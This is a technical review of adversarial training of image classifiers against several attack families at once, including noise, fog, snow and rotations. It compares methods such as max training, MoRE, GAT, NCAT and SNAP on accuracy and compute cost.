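The nine experts are one network trained on clean images and two for each family: ℓ2 noise at 0.5 and 1.0, ℓ∞ noise at 6/255 and 8/255, and two settings each of fog and snow. Xu and colleagues first train the experts separately, then freeze all but the last layer of each and train these layers together with the gate. In this second stage, they attack the whole system with PGD, alternating between kinds of noise. A gate trained only on attacks against single experts might appear robust because of gradient masking.

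The resulting accuracies, in percent, are better than those of max training but still well below the specialists' in fog and snow:

| Tested on | Specialist | Max training | MoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.73 to 87.57 | 69.88 | 83.12 |
| Fixed fog | 88.44 | 60.75 | 65.21 |
| Fixed snow | 82.69 | 53.04 | 61.97 |
| ℓ∞ noise (PGD) | 48.01 | 37.40 | 40.86 |
| ℓ2 noise (PGD) | 47.97 | 37.85 | 47.03 |

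MoRE also beats max training under both forms of RayS and under ℓ2 DeepFool. It does worse only under ℓ∞ DeepFool, where it scores 45.5% against 48.4% for max training. Adding the weather experts to a version of MoRE without them reduced its robustness by only 1.1 points under ℓ∞ PGD and 1.7 under ℓ2 PGD, so the families interfere less with one another in this design.

Xu and colleagues say MoRE performs about as well as the individual experts, or sometimes better. That is roughly true for ℓ2 noise, but MoRE is 23 points behind the fog specialist and 21 behind the snow specialist. The shortfall is surprising because MoRE contains both of those experts. The test fog is always of the same type and isn't designed to fool the gate, so a gate that recognized it and relied on the fog experts should come close to 88%. Perhaps the gate spreads its weights so widely that the noise specialists, which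 misclassify about four in five foggy images, can outweigh the fog experts. Retraining the last layers may also have made the fog experts worse.

MoRE consists of nine experts and a gate, each a ResNet-18, so it has about ten times the parameters of the max-trained network and needs about ten times the computation for each image. Xu and colleagues do not compare it with a single max-trained network of similar total size, so some of its advantage may come from size alone.

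### ℓ∞ noise with ℓ1 noise or Elastic warps

Losses in other mixed unions depend strongly on the choice of budgets. In 2020, Kang and colleagues used max training to train ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 against pairs of attacks. Two pairs, neither of which included weather, combined ℓ∞ noise with either ℓ1 noise or Elastic warps.

The table gives rounded UAR scores, where 100 matches the reference networks. Each specialist trained on one attack at the same budget as in the pair. The ℓ1 budgets look large because the ℓ1 norm sums the changes to about 150,000 color values, each on a 0-to-255 scale. The last row, with ℓ2 noise, is for comparison.

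| Pair, with training budgets | ℓ∞ score, pair | ℓ∞ score, specialist | Other score, pair | Other score, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (2) and ℓ1 (76,500) | 48 | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| ℓ∞ (4) and ℓ1 (153,000) | 51 | 72 | 72 | 81 |
| ℓ∞ (8) and ℓ1 (306,000) | 44 | 83 | 62 | 87 |
| ℓ∞ (4) and Elastic (2) | 68 | 72 | 63 | 68 |
| ℓ∞ (8) and Elastic (4) | 35 | 83 | 65 | 81 |
| ℓ∞ (16) and Elastic (8) | 69 | 89 | 43 | 91 |
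| ℓ∞ (8) and ℓ2 (2,400) | 80 | 83 | 87 | 89 |

Combining ℓ∞ with ℓ2 noise reduced robustness by at most three points at these budgets. Robustness fell by four to five points for the weakest Elastic pair, but for the strongest it fell by 20 points under ℓ∞ noise and 48 under Elastic.

Networks trained on ℓ1 noise alone scored 50, 54 and 59 against ℓ∞ noise at the three budgets, all higher than networks trained on both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise. Adding the ℓ∞ attack to training therefore made the networks less robust to ℓ∞ noise. If the two families merely competed, robustness to ℓ∞ noise should have risen while robustness to ℓ1 noise fell. Both fell, so a conflict between features cannot fully explain the loss, and the result points to a failure of the training procedure.

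The Elastic results look more like training that neglected one of the two attacks. In the middle pair, the ℓ∞ score of 35 is almost the same as the 36 of a network trained on Elastic alone, as though the network had hardly trained on the ℓ∞ attack. At the next budgets the imbalance reverses, and the network is far weaker against Elastic than against ℓ∞ noise. Kang and colleagues matched the two budgets in each Elastic pair by ATA, but this evidently did not keep the training balanced.

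Kang and colleagues trained networks separately on optimized fog and snow attacks, but they did not combine either attack with noise. They intended the attacks for testing and advised users of their benchmark not to train on them, which may help explain why the obvious experiment of training on weather and noise together is still missing.

### Optimized weather and noise together

The most direct evidence on optimized weather is the 2025 study by Wang, Wei and colleagues, whose 21 attacks include optimized fog and snow. They started from networks trained on ℓ∞ noise (CIFAR-10) or ℓ2 noise (CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and retrained them for ten epochs. The budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ noise, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. They adjusted the other attacks' budgets so that the original CIFAR-10 network kept 20% to 60% accuracy under most of them.

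They report averages over groups of attacks and give no separate accuracies for fog and snow. On SVHN the two share a group with blur. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Data set | Tested on | Before | Average training | Wang, Wei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean images | 82.90 | 84.56 | 85.26 |
| | Three norms | 31.13 | 53.47 | 52.91 |
| | 18 other attacks | 35.88 | 49.46 | 50.67 |
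| CIFAR-100 | Clean images | 48.00 | 57.78 | 58.54 |
| | Three norms | 19.03 | 28.56 | 29.23 |
| | 18 other attacks | 14.19 | 26.29 | 26.75 |
| SVHN | Clean images | 80.40 | 93.02 | 93.86 |
| | Snow, fog and blur | 41.67 | 63.51 | 63.81 |
| | 18 other attacks | 38.74 | 49.15 | 51.71 |

Every group improved, and clean accuracy rose instead of collapsing as it had in 2021. One reason may be that the training loss in Wang, Wei and colleagues' method gives clean images a weight of one-ninth. On SVHN, a network gained about 22 points against a group made up mostly of optimized weather and also improved against the remaining attacks, which include all three norms.

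But these gains are measured against the starting network, which had trained on a single norm, so they don't show how much robustness is lost compared with specialists. A fog-trained network might score well above 64% on the same fog. The average over the norms can also rise while robustness to one norm falls. The original CIFAR-10 network had trained only on ℓ∞ noise, so large gains under ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise could outweigh a drop under ℓ∞.

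A test with different weights says more about how much the families compete. Wang, Wei and colleagues varied the weight of each norm on CIFAR-10 and kept the weight of the other 18 attacks at 1. Accuracies are in percent:

| Weight of each norm | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three norms | 50.37 | 52.57 | 52.91 | 53.18 |
| 18 other attacks | 52.96 | 52.52 | 50.67 | 49.19 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 12 increases the norm-bounded attacks' share of the total weight from one-seventh to two-thirds. Accuracy under these attacks rises by only 2.8 points, while accuracy under the other attacks falls by 3.8 points. This trade-off is small for such a large change in weight.

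The same holds as the number of families grows. Wang, Wei and colleagues always trained on the three norms and added the other attacks in six groups. As they added groups, robustness to the norms declined slightly but steadily, while average robustness to all the attacks increased. Adding other groups had little effect on robustness to the group with Snow, Gabor and JPEG. Adding the group made up of Fog and two attacks on edges and textures slightly reduced robustness to two other groups. Because these three attacks were added together, the experiment cannot show whether Fog was responsible.

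Noise training also seems to harm robustness to optimized weather attacks less than robustness to fixed fog. In a preliminary experiment, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained the ℓ∞-robust network for three epochs on one attack at a time. Training on noise improved robustness to most of the other attacks, and ℓ1 noise was particularly helpful against weather-like and geometric ones. However, training on most of the non-noise attacks reduced robustness to noise.

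*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* also combines noise and optimized weather by fine-tuning an ℓ2-trained network on Snow. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a union-trained network's accuracy under optimized fog or snow with a specialist's, so the size of the loss on those attacks remains unknown.

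## Does resisting each family separately protect against both at once?

Resisting each family separately does not protect against both at once. Union accuracy is measured by attacking each image with fog and with noise separately. Adding noise to an already foggy image produces a change that belongs to neither family, and ordinary union training never includes such images.

Suppose a classifier gives each image a score and classifies it correctly as long as the score stays above zero. One image has a score of 10. The worst fog lowers the score by 8 and the worst noise lowers it by 6, so the classifier resists each attack alone. If the two effects add up, fog and noise together lower the score to −4, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

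Union accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against an attacker who may use both families on the same image. The gap between the two depends partly on the budgets. An affine attack splits a single budget between the families, while a stacked attack applies them one after another, each with its full budget.

### Splitting one budget between two families

Tramèr and Boneh introduced the affine attack in 2019. The attacker picks a fraction β for each image, scales the first family's budget by β and the second's by 1 − β, and combines the two changes. For two kinds of pixel noise, the allowed set is

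$$S_{\text{affine}} = \{\, r_1 + r_2 : r_1 \in \beta S_1,\; r_2 \in (1-\beta) S_2,\; 0 \le \beta \le 1 \,\}$$

Setting β to 0 or 1 gives an ordinary attack from one family, so the affine attack is at least as strong as the union.

Claim 3 in their paper states that mixing two norms gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, which answers with the sign of w·x + b. Adding noise r changes the score by w·r, so noise of half the size does half the damage. If the two families can lower the score by at most $D_1$ and $D_2$, a mixture can lower it by at most

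$$\beta D_1 + (1-\beta) D_2 \le \max(D_1, D_2)$$

If one attack lowers the score by 8 at full budget and the other lowers it by 6, using both at half budget lowers it by 7, which is less than the first attack achieves alone. The argument also applies to networks that are linear over the perturbations the budgets allow around each image.

Resisting each family separately can fail to protect a non-linear classifier against both at once. This includes the classifier that keeps a union accuracy of at least 65% on the artificial data of Theorem 1. An affine attacker can use two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 to cancel the weak features' slight correlation with the label. The attacker can then use the remaining third of the ℓ1 budget of 3, a change of 1, to set the strong feature to zero. The features then contain no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

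Rotations and translations break the rule even for linear classifiers, because half of the movement budget can do all of the damage. Theorem 4 proves this for the artificial data on which Theorem 2 is based, assuming that all weights are positive and that the strong feature has the largest. The proof constructs an image that resists each attack alone but not the mixture. In round numbers, with 49 positions to which the attacker can move the strong feature:

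1. The image has a score of 11, and full-strength ℓ∞ noise lowers it by 10. The classifier is still right, with a score of 1.
2. The most damaging movement swaps the strong feature with its neighbor, which also lowers the score by 10. The classifier is right again.
3. That swap needs only 2 of the 49 positions, so the affine attacker keeps 47/49 of the noise budget. The swap and the noise together lower the score by about 19.6, to −8.6.

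Tramèr and Boneh also ran affine attacks on their max-trained networks. For noise with rotations, they drew random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, attacked each result with the remaining noise budget and kept the worst. For the two norms, they updated the two kinds of noise in alternation. The accuracies are in percent:

| Data set | Families | Union accuracy | Under the affine attack |
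|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotations | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotations | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

They consider the small, three-point drop for the two norms consistent with Claim 3. There may be a drop at all because the network is not quite linear or because the mixed attack searched more thoroughly. The drops with rotations may be underestimates, since the affine attack only sampled rotations, while the separate rotation attack tried every rotation on a grid.

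Neither result covers fog. The proof of Claim 3 would extend to fog on a linear classifier if halving the fog budget halved the change to every pixel, which is roughly how thin haze behaves. But an attacker has little reason to split the budget between fog and noise. On a foggy day, the fog is already there, and the attacker can still use the whole noise budget. Claim 3 doesn't protect against this, because the damage from two full-strength attacks on a linear classifier adds up, even when both are norm-bounded.

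### Training on stacked attacks

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks directly on stacked attacks. Their union consists of ℓ∞ noise and five changes to the whole image, none of them weather-like: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. The attacker may turn the hue to any angle, multiply saturation and contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, shift brightness by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rotate the image by up to 10 degrees. The noise budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

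The attack applies one change at a time, running PGD on its parameters, such as the angle of rotation, before moving on to the next. Optimizing all the parameters together generally gave a weaker attack, perhaps because the search involves more variables.

Order matters, because rotating a noisy image and adding noise to a rotated one give different results. Six changes allow 720 orders, too many to try for each image, so the attack learns an order by gradient ascent. It keeps a table of weights $z_{ij}$, where $z_{ij}$ is the weight of attack j at position i, and every row and column adds up to 1. At each position it blends the results of all the attacks:

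$$x^{i} = \sum_{j} z_{ij}\, A_j(x^{i-1}, \delta_j)$$

The gradient of the loss on the final blend shows which weights to raise. After the update, the program rescales the rows and columns and assigns each attack to a single position. It repeats the whole attack in the new order, up to five times, and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the input.

Generalized adversarial training (GAT) uses these images in the usual min-max objective. It trains on a single version of each image with all six changes, whereas max training would choose one of six attacked versions. GAT applies the changes in the same order to every image in a batch, using either a random or a learned order. It never stops the attack early, so every image gets all six changes. Hsiung and colleagues started from networks that already resisted ℓ∞ noise, because training from scratch was unstable.

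These are the accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard set of four strong noise attacks. The last two columns use the learned order.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ noise (AutoAttack) | Five color and rotation changes | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise only | 87.0 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| GAT, random order | 82.3 | 38.7 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
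| GAT, learned order | 82.1 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

The ℓ∞-trained network scored at least 70% under each color change or rotation alone and about 50% under noise alone, but 3.7% under the stack. GAT raised accuracy under the stack to 21.8%, but lowered clean accuracy by about five points and accuracy under noise by about seven. On ImageNet, GAT raised accuracy under the stack from 2.8% to 11.8%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 28.9% to 20.9%.

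The same experiments also give a rough measure of the gap between the union and the stack. Among the clean CIFAR-10 images that the last network in the table labels correctly, AutoAttack fools it on 49.0%, and each of the other five attacks fools it on 1.6% to 5.8%. These shares add up to 63.9%, so even if no two attacks succeed on the same image, at least 36.1% of the images resist all six separately. Only 26.5% resist the stack, so the stack fools the network on more than a quarter of the images that resist each attack separately.

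Hsiung and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, ordinary adversarial training on images with random color changes and rotations already applied. On a larger network, this gave 9.8% accuracy under all six attacks, compared with 20.1% for GAT with random ordering. Adding fixed fog to the training images before a noise attack might similarly leave a network vulnerable to noise on optimized fog.

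Hsiung and colleagues didn't compare GAT with a network that used max training on the same six families, so their results don't show how much of GAT's advantage comes from stacking the attacks and how much comes from including color changes and rotations in training.

### The CARBEN benchmark

*CARBEN* (Hsiung et al., 2022) presents a website where visitors can stack the six changes on an image, adjust their strength and order, and see how a network's prediction changes. Its leaderboard ranks networks by accuracy under all six changes combined. In 2022 a GAT network led the CIFAR-10 ranking with 21.7%. The third-place network scored 66.1% under AutoAttack, compared with the GAT network's 41.9%, but only 4.9% under the combined changes.

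Hsiung and colleagues also took the ten best ℓ∞-robust networks from RobustBench and ranked them again under the stack. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.38, or 0.16 when they left noise out of the stack. They conclude that testing only on norm-bounded noise gives a biased picture. That seems right, although a low correlation is not surprising in a sample of only ten networks with similar scores, all from the top of one leaderboard.

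Dai and colleagues, who built MultiRobustBench, doubt that CARBEN reflects true robustness to multiple attacks because its attacks are too weak. A rotation or hue shift changes the whole image uniformly, whereas StAdv and ReColor optimize over individual pixels. The single-attack results support their objection, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 82% accuracy under the hue attack and 88% to 94% under each of the other four. But this doesn't weaken the case against relying on union accuracy, because if changes this mild do so much damage in combination, stacks of stronger ones would probably do more.

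### Noise on a foggy image

Some of Hsiung and colleagues' stacked attacks come close to fog. An even white haze that hides 20% of the scene multiplies every color value by 0.8 and adds 0.2, and their contrast and brightness budgets allow both changes. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had 53.5% accuracy under PGD noise alone and 19.1% when the attacker could also change brightness and contrast. For GAT with learned ordering, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 32.5%. The attacker may have darkened many of the images instead, so these figures do not measure the effect of haze. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that adversarial training significantly lowered accuracy on both fog and low contrast, so the two seem to affect noise-trained networks similarly.

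Noise does more damage when it comes last. On ImageNet, noise alone fooled the ℓ∞-trained network on 46.3% of the images it had classified correctly. A contrast change followed by noise fooled it on 58.2%, while the reverse order fooled it on 48.8%. An attacker who adds noise last can fit it to the altered image, but a change made afterwards may disrupt noise that was fitted to the original.

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing fog combined with noise. It used a genetic algorithm to search for damaging sequences of attacks. The candidates included 17 fixed ImageNet-C corruptions at the mildest level, fog among them, as well as rotations, shifts and an ℓ∞ noise attack with a budget of 16/255. The best sequence applied fog twice and then optimized the noise. Of the five strong sequences the paper illustrates, four include fog and all five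 end with noise.

The two leading defenses from a public contest to tell birds from bicycles were each close to 100% accurate under corruptions, rotations or noise alone, but their accuracy fell to around zero when the attacks were applied in sequence. In another example, a one-step noise attack on images already rotated or shifted produced an error rate 26% higher than using whichever of the two attacks worked better on each image.

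Mao and colleagues blame the collapse on the defenses overfitting to single attacks. Weak testing may also have contributed. Their noise attack estimates gradients by trial and error, and a stronger one might have fooled the defenses without any fog. The fog pattern was also fixed, so the attacker could choose whether to use fog but not where it was thickest.

No published study appears to apply optimized fog or snow and pixel noise to the same image. Kaufmann and colleagues define fog and snow as separate attacks, and Xu and colleagues tested weather and noise on separate copies of each image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training on images with several natural changes at once, which improved robustness by nearly 25% over baseline methods, but the combinations included only natural changes. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*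 (2026) compares how well an optimized fog attack, PGD and AutoAttack survive defenses such as JPEG compression, but runs the three attacks separately.

Published accuracies under weather or noise alone are upper bounds on accuracy against an attacker who can use both. The max-trained network of Xu and colleagues scored 37.4% under ℓ∞ noise, so it would score at most that against such an attacker, and probably much less.

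A developer could measure robustness to both attacks at once by optimizing the fog first and then running PGD on the foggy image. Max training could include this stacked attack as one more family, although nobody has measured how much that would reduce clean accuracy. The attack budgets would also need checking, because Kaufmann and colleagues' human raters saw one attack at a time, and fog and noise that each leave a picture recognizable might together hide what it shows.

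## How much extra compute does union training need, and can it be cut?

Max and average training over four attack families need about four times as much compute as adversarial training on one family, while alternating training needs about as much as training on one family. In a direct comparison from 2025, max training had the best union accuracy, and average training did no better than random alternation despite using about four times as much compute. Several methods reduce compute further, but researchers have tested most of them only on pixel noise.

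### Passes per batch

A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network and computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradients of that loss. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass, and so does the weight update. Adversarial training with a single 10-step attack therefore takes 11 of each per batch, while ordinary training takes one of each.

The table gives the counts for n families with K attack steps each. One pass covers one version of every image in the batch.

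| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total for n = 4, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family | K + 1 | K + 1 | 22 |
| Max | nK + n + 1 | nK + 1 | 86 |
| Average | n(K + 1) | n(K + 1) | 88 |
| Alternating | K + 1 | K + 1 | 22 |

Max training uses n extra forward passes to compare the final losses, while average training uses its extra passes to update the weights with all n versions. The nK attack steps make up nearly all of the compute for both, so compute grows linearly with the number of families. Alternating training runs one attack per batch regardless of the number of families, so with 21 families it would take 22 passes per batch, compared with 462 for average training.

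For three norms, the formulas give 65 passes for max training and 22 for single-norm training. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) similarly reports that max training takes nearly three times as much compute as single-norm training, while random alternation takes the same amount as single-norm training. But when alternation covers four attack families, each is used in only a quarter of the batches.

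### Slower attacks and weather rendering

Some attacks need more steps than others. Kang and colleagues used 30 for Elastic warps. If one of four families needs 30 steps instead of 10, max training takes 126 passes per batch instead of 86. Alternating training takes 62 passes on batches that use the 30-step attack, which raises its average from 22 to 32.

A weather-like attack also has to run its renderer forward and backward at every step. For fog, this adds very little arithmetic. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture needs a grid of about 66,000 values, and the diamond-square algorithm computes each with a few operations. One forward pass through a ResNet-50 takes about four billion multiplications. The running time may still grow noticeably, because the algorithm fills the grid in rounds and graphics processors are inefficient at running many small operations in sequence. Kang and colleagues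 describe their attacks as fast, and their optimized snow as faster than the usual synthetic snow, but there appear to be no published timings of the rendering alone.

StAdv and ReColor also transform the image at every step, and their training times show that such overheads can be large. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network for 25 epochs on one attack at a time, using 10 attack steps in every case. Training took 3.9 hours for ℓ∞ noise and 4.1 for ℓ2 noise, but 6.6 to 6.9 hours for StAdv and 7.4 to 7.8 for ReColor. Counting only passes through the network would therefore underestimate the training time needed to add StAdv or ReColor to noise training.

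### Max, average and alternating training compared

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch on ℓ2 noise, StAdv, ℓ∞ noise and ReColor together. The union includes no weather. Accuracies are in percent:

| Training | Clean | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 84.30 | 54.18 | 37.44 | 61.09 |
| Average | 87.77 | 54.50 | 30.39 | 51.55 |
| Alternating (random) | 86.32 | 54.27 | 30.76 | 13.15 |

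Max training, average training and random alternation have practically the same average accuracy. Max training raises union accuracy by about seven points but lowers clean accuracy by two to three points. Average training takes almost four times as many hours as random alternation, and its only gain is slightly better clean accuracy.

Part of max training's advantage in union accuracy may come from how the researchers chose which epoch of each run to keep. They kept the epoch with the highest union accuracy only for max training. For average training they kept the one with the highest average accuracy, and for alternation the one with the highest accuracy under randomly drawn attacks.

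The reported training hours also depend on when each network performed best. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues ran training for 100 epochs, then multiplied the run's full duration by the fraction completed at the best epoch. An 80-hour run that peaked at epoch 70 would count as 56 hours. The figures therefore show how long training would have taken with perfect early stopping, not how long each step takes.

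Their shorter runs, which start from an already robust network, give a cleaner measure because the hours cover every epoch. Over 25 epochs, max training on all four families took 19.7 and 21.4 hours in two experiments, while a form of alternating training took about 6 hours in both. Max training therefore took 3.3 to 3.6 times as long, close to the 3.9 times expected from the pass counts. The ratio in the table is higher, at 4.6, probably because max training reached its best epoch later or because the machines differed.

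The paper's appendix shows how the hours grow with the number of families. In this series, the researchers started with ℓ∞ noise and added StAdv, ReColor and ℓ2 noise in that order:

| Families | Max | Average | Alternating (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 47.2 | 39.7 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 55.5 | 50.5 | 12.4 |

These timings are rough. The appendix and the main text list different hours for four-family runs with identical accuracies. In another series, max training on three families took 79.0 hours, longer than on four, although at the speed of the shorter runs, 100 epochs should take only about 52.

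Alternation needed relatively more compute on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its training time rose from 2.6 hours with two attack families to 9.6 hours with four, compared with 14.6 hours for max training. The best epoch coming later and the ReColor attack being slow could both have contributed. Union accuracy was 45.7% with alternation, 47.9% with average training and 55.3% with max training, so the extra compute again improved accuracy mainly for max training.

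Using four times the compute adds a lot of training time on larger images. At the speed of Kang and colleagues' ImageNet-100 runs, max training over four attack families would take roughly 750 hours on a V100 GPU.

### Fewer attack steps

The simplest saving is to shorten the attacks. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, timed average training and MSD with different numbers of steps. They used all three norms, CIFAR-10 and a single P100 processor. Union accuracy is in percent:

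| Attack steps | Average, union | Average, hours | MSD, union | MSD, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.4 | 70.3 | 47.0 | 28.2 |
| 30 | – | – | 44.9 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 40.4 | 30.6 | 37.3 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 38.9 | 15.9 | 33.3 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 33.7 | 8.2 | 12.6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 3.9 | – | – |

With average training, cutting the number of steps from 50 to 10 lowers union accuracy by only 1.5 points and reduces training time by more than three-quarters. The same cut lowers MSD's union accuracy by almost 14 points. With five steps, MSD does worse than training on ℓ∞ noise alone, which reached 15.7% union accuracy after about three hours.

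### Single-step training

Training with one attack step usually leads to catastrophic overfitting, which Mądry and colleagues saw with one-step attacks in 2017. Training against ℓ1 noise is especially prone to this, and can overfit even with 10 steps. In *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022) introduced NCAT, a method that avoids the problem.

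NCAT trains on the loss

$$\ell(f(X),Y) + \lambda\,\lVert f(X+\Delta)-f(X)\rVert_*$$

where X is a batch of images, Y their labels, Δ the noise and f(X) a table of class scores with one row per image. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second penalizes changes in the scores, measured by the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For a given total amount of change, this norm is larger when the images' scores change in many different directions. The attack maximizes a similar expression, so it produces varied noise across the batch, which makes overfitting to one pattern harder.

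That alone did not prevent the collapse under ℓ1 noise. Sriramanan and colleagues also raise the budget gradually from zero during training and use a running average of the weights for the final network. NCAT alternates between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ batches and leaves out ℓ2 noise, because robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise largely carries over to ℓ2.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in percent. The step counts are totals per batch over all norms. Random alternation averages 13.3 steps because it uses 20 for ℓ1 noise and 10 for each of the others.

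| Training | Attack steps | Clean, ResNet-18 | Union, ResNet-18 | Union, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 30 | 80.4 | 44.0 | 47.4 |
| MSD | 50 | 81.1 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| Average | 30 | 84.6 | 40.1 | 45.1 |
| Alternating (random) | 13.3 | 83.9 | 40.4 | 45.7 |
| NCAT | 1 | 80.3 | 42.6 | 44.6 |
| NCAT, larger λ | 1 | 77.5 | 43.7 | – |

On the small network, NCAT comes within 1.4 points of max training's union accuracy with one-thirtieth of the attack steps. The saving in total compute is smaller because the penalty requires outputs for both clean and attacked images. The published algorithm implies about seven passes per batch, compared with 65 for max training. A larger λ nearly closes the gap in union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by three points. On the much larger WideResNet, NCAT does worse than even random alternation.

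Single-step training may also need retuning for each data set. *SORA* (2026) reports that the single-norm method on which NCAT builds collapsed at its usual λ of 4 on data sets with more classes, so the paper used λ = 1 for those. However, Sriramanan and colleagues trained NCAT successfully on ImageNet-100, with a union accuracy of 41.5%.

### Shaped noise

Patil and colleagues' method, SNAP, avoids union attacks by training only on ℓ∞ attacks and adding random noise to every image before it enters the network. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution of the same variance, and this helps against ℓ1 attacks that change a few pixels a lot. Every ten epochs, the program runs an ℓ2 attack on a fifth of the training images and shifts more of the noise to the color values that the attack changes most, keeping the total strength of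 the noise fixed.

Patil and colleagues chose this approach because ℓ∞ training makes attacks under the three norms more alike. These attacks point in many directions in an ordinary network, but in an ℓ∞-trained one they lie mostly within about 250 of the roughly 3,000 possible directions, so a modest amount of random noise can help against all of them.

The table shows the effect of adding SNAP to three training methods on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and FastAdv uses single-step attacks.

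| Base method | ℓ∞ accuracy | Union accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.8 → 44.8 | 15.0 → 35.6 | 354 → 403 |
| TRADES | 50.2 → 45.2 | 19.7 → 41.2 | 516 → 566 |
| FastAdv | 46.2 → 40.4 | 13.2 → 30.8 | 47 → 69 |

SNAP loses four to six points of accuracy under ℓ∞ noise and gains 18 to 22 points of union accuracy. Patil and colleagues report that it adds about 10% to training time, which is a fair estimate for the slower methods, but it adds nearly 50% for FastAdv. The small overhead also made training on ImageNet feasible, where SNAP raised a ResNet-50's union accuracy from 12.6% to 32.4% at small perturbation budgets, with 5% more training time.

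SNAP moves some of the compute from training to inference, because it averages predictions over random noise and the network must process several noisy copies of each image. SNAP's accuracies come from PGD tests, while Sriramanan and colleagues tested NCAT with AutoAttack, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

### Choosing attacks with a bandit algorithm

Alternating training already needs little extra compute, so Wang, Wei and colleagues tried to make it more accurate by choosing the attacks better. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines without knowing how well each one pays. Each attack is a machine, and the reward is the improvement in robustness from training on it.

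The reward $R_v$ for attack v has two parts. One is how fast the logarithm of the loss under v has recently been falling. The other gives v a share of the credit or blame for changes in the losses under the other attacks, in proportion to how often the program used v in the meantime. The score is then

$$\tilde{R}_v = e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log \sum_j N_j}{N_v}}$$

where $N_v$ counts how often the program has chosen v, and α sets how strongly the rewards matter. The second term raises the score of rarely used attacks so that their rewards do not go out of date. The program draws each attack with a probability proportional to its score times a weight that the developer sets.

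All of this uses losses that training already computes. With 21 attacks, ten epochs took 2,408 seconds on average over the three data sets, compared with 2,387 for random alternation and 47,241 for average training. These times exclude the starting networks' earlier adversarial training.

The gain in robust accuracy over random choice was at most half a point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, about as much as the results varied between repeated runs. The larger gain on SVHN disappeared when Wang, Wei and colleagues removed the part of the reward that tracks effects on other attacks. PCGrad did slightly better on CIFAR-10 but took 20 times as long.

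They also compared total compute on MultiRobustBench. With a WideResNet, their method had an average competitiveness ratio of 61.1 and used 52 PFLOPs (one PFLOP here is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations). The noise-generator method of Madaan and colleagues reached 63.5 but used 621 PFLOPs. It is unclear whether the 52 PFLOPs include training the starting network.

### Savings that carry over to fog and snow

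Random alternation and bandit selection work with any attack that produces a loss, and Wang, Wei and colleagues used both with optimized fog and snow. Training on a chosen subset of the images should also work. In *L∞-Robustness and Beyond*, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2022) made adversarial training two to three times faster this way, with a slight loss of accuracy. Their method also handles perceptual attacks, which aren't defined by a pixel norm. Combined with max training, it could offset much of the extra compute that four attack families require, but it might also discard images on which a less common attack does the most damage.

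SNAP depends on the geometry of pixel noise, and random noise on separate pixels does not resemble smooth haze. Patil and colleagues say that attacks that are not norm-bounded need more work.

NCAT's penalty and growing budget could be used with fog because they need only the network's outputs and an adjustable attack strength. But its ℓ1 step uses a formula specific to that norm, and leaving out ℓ2 noise works only because the norms overlap. A single attack step may also be far too few for weather, where even multi-step PGD may miss the worst case. Low-compute training on noise also doesn't make up for leaving out visible attacks. In the supplement to their paper, Sriramanan and colleagues report that the NCAT network had only 14.9% accuracy under the Gabor attack.

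A developer who wants to add only fog to existing noise training may not need any of these methods. With two families and 10 steps each, max training takes 44 passes per batch, twice as many as training on noise alone, plus the time to render the fog.

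## Can a new attack family be added to a model that is already robust?

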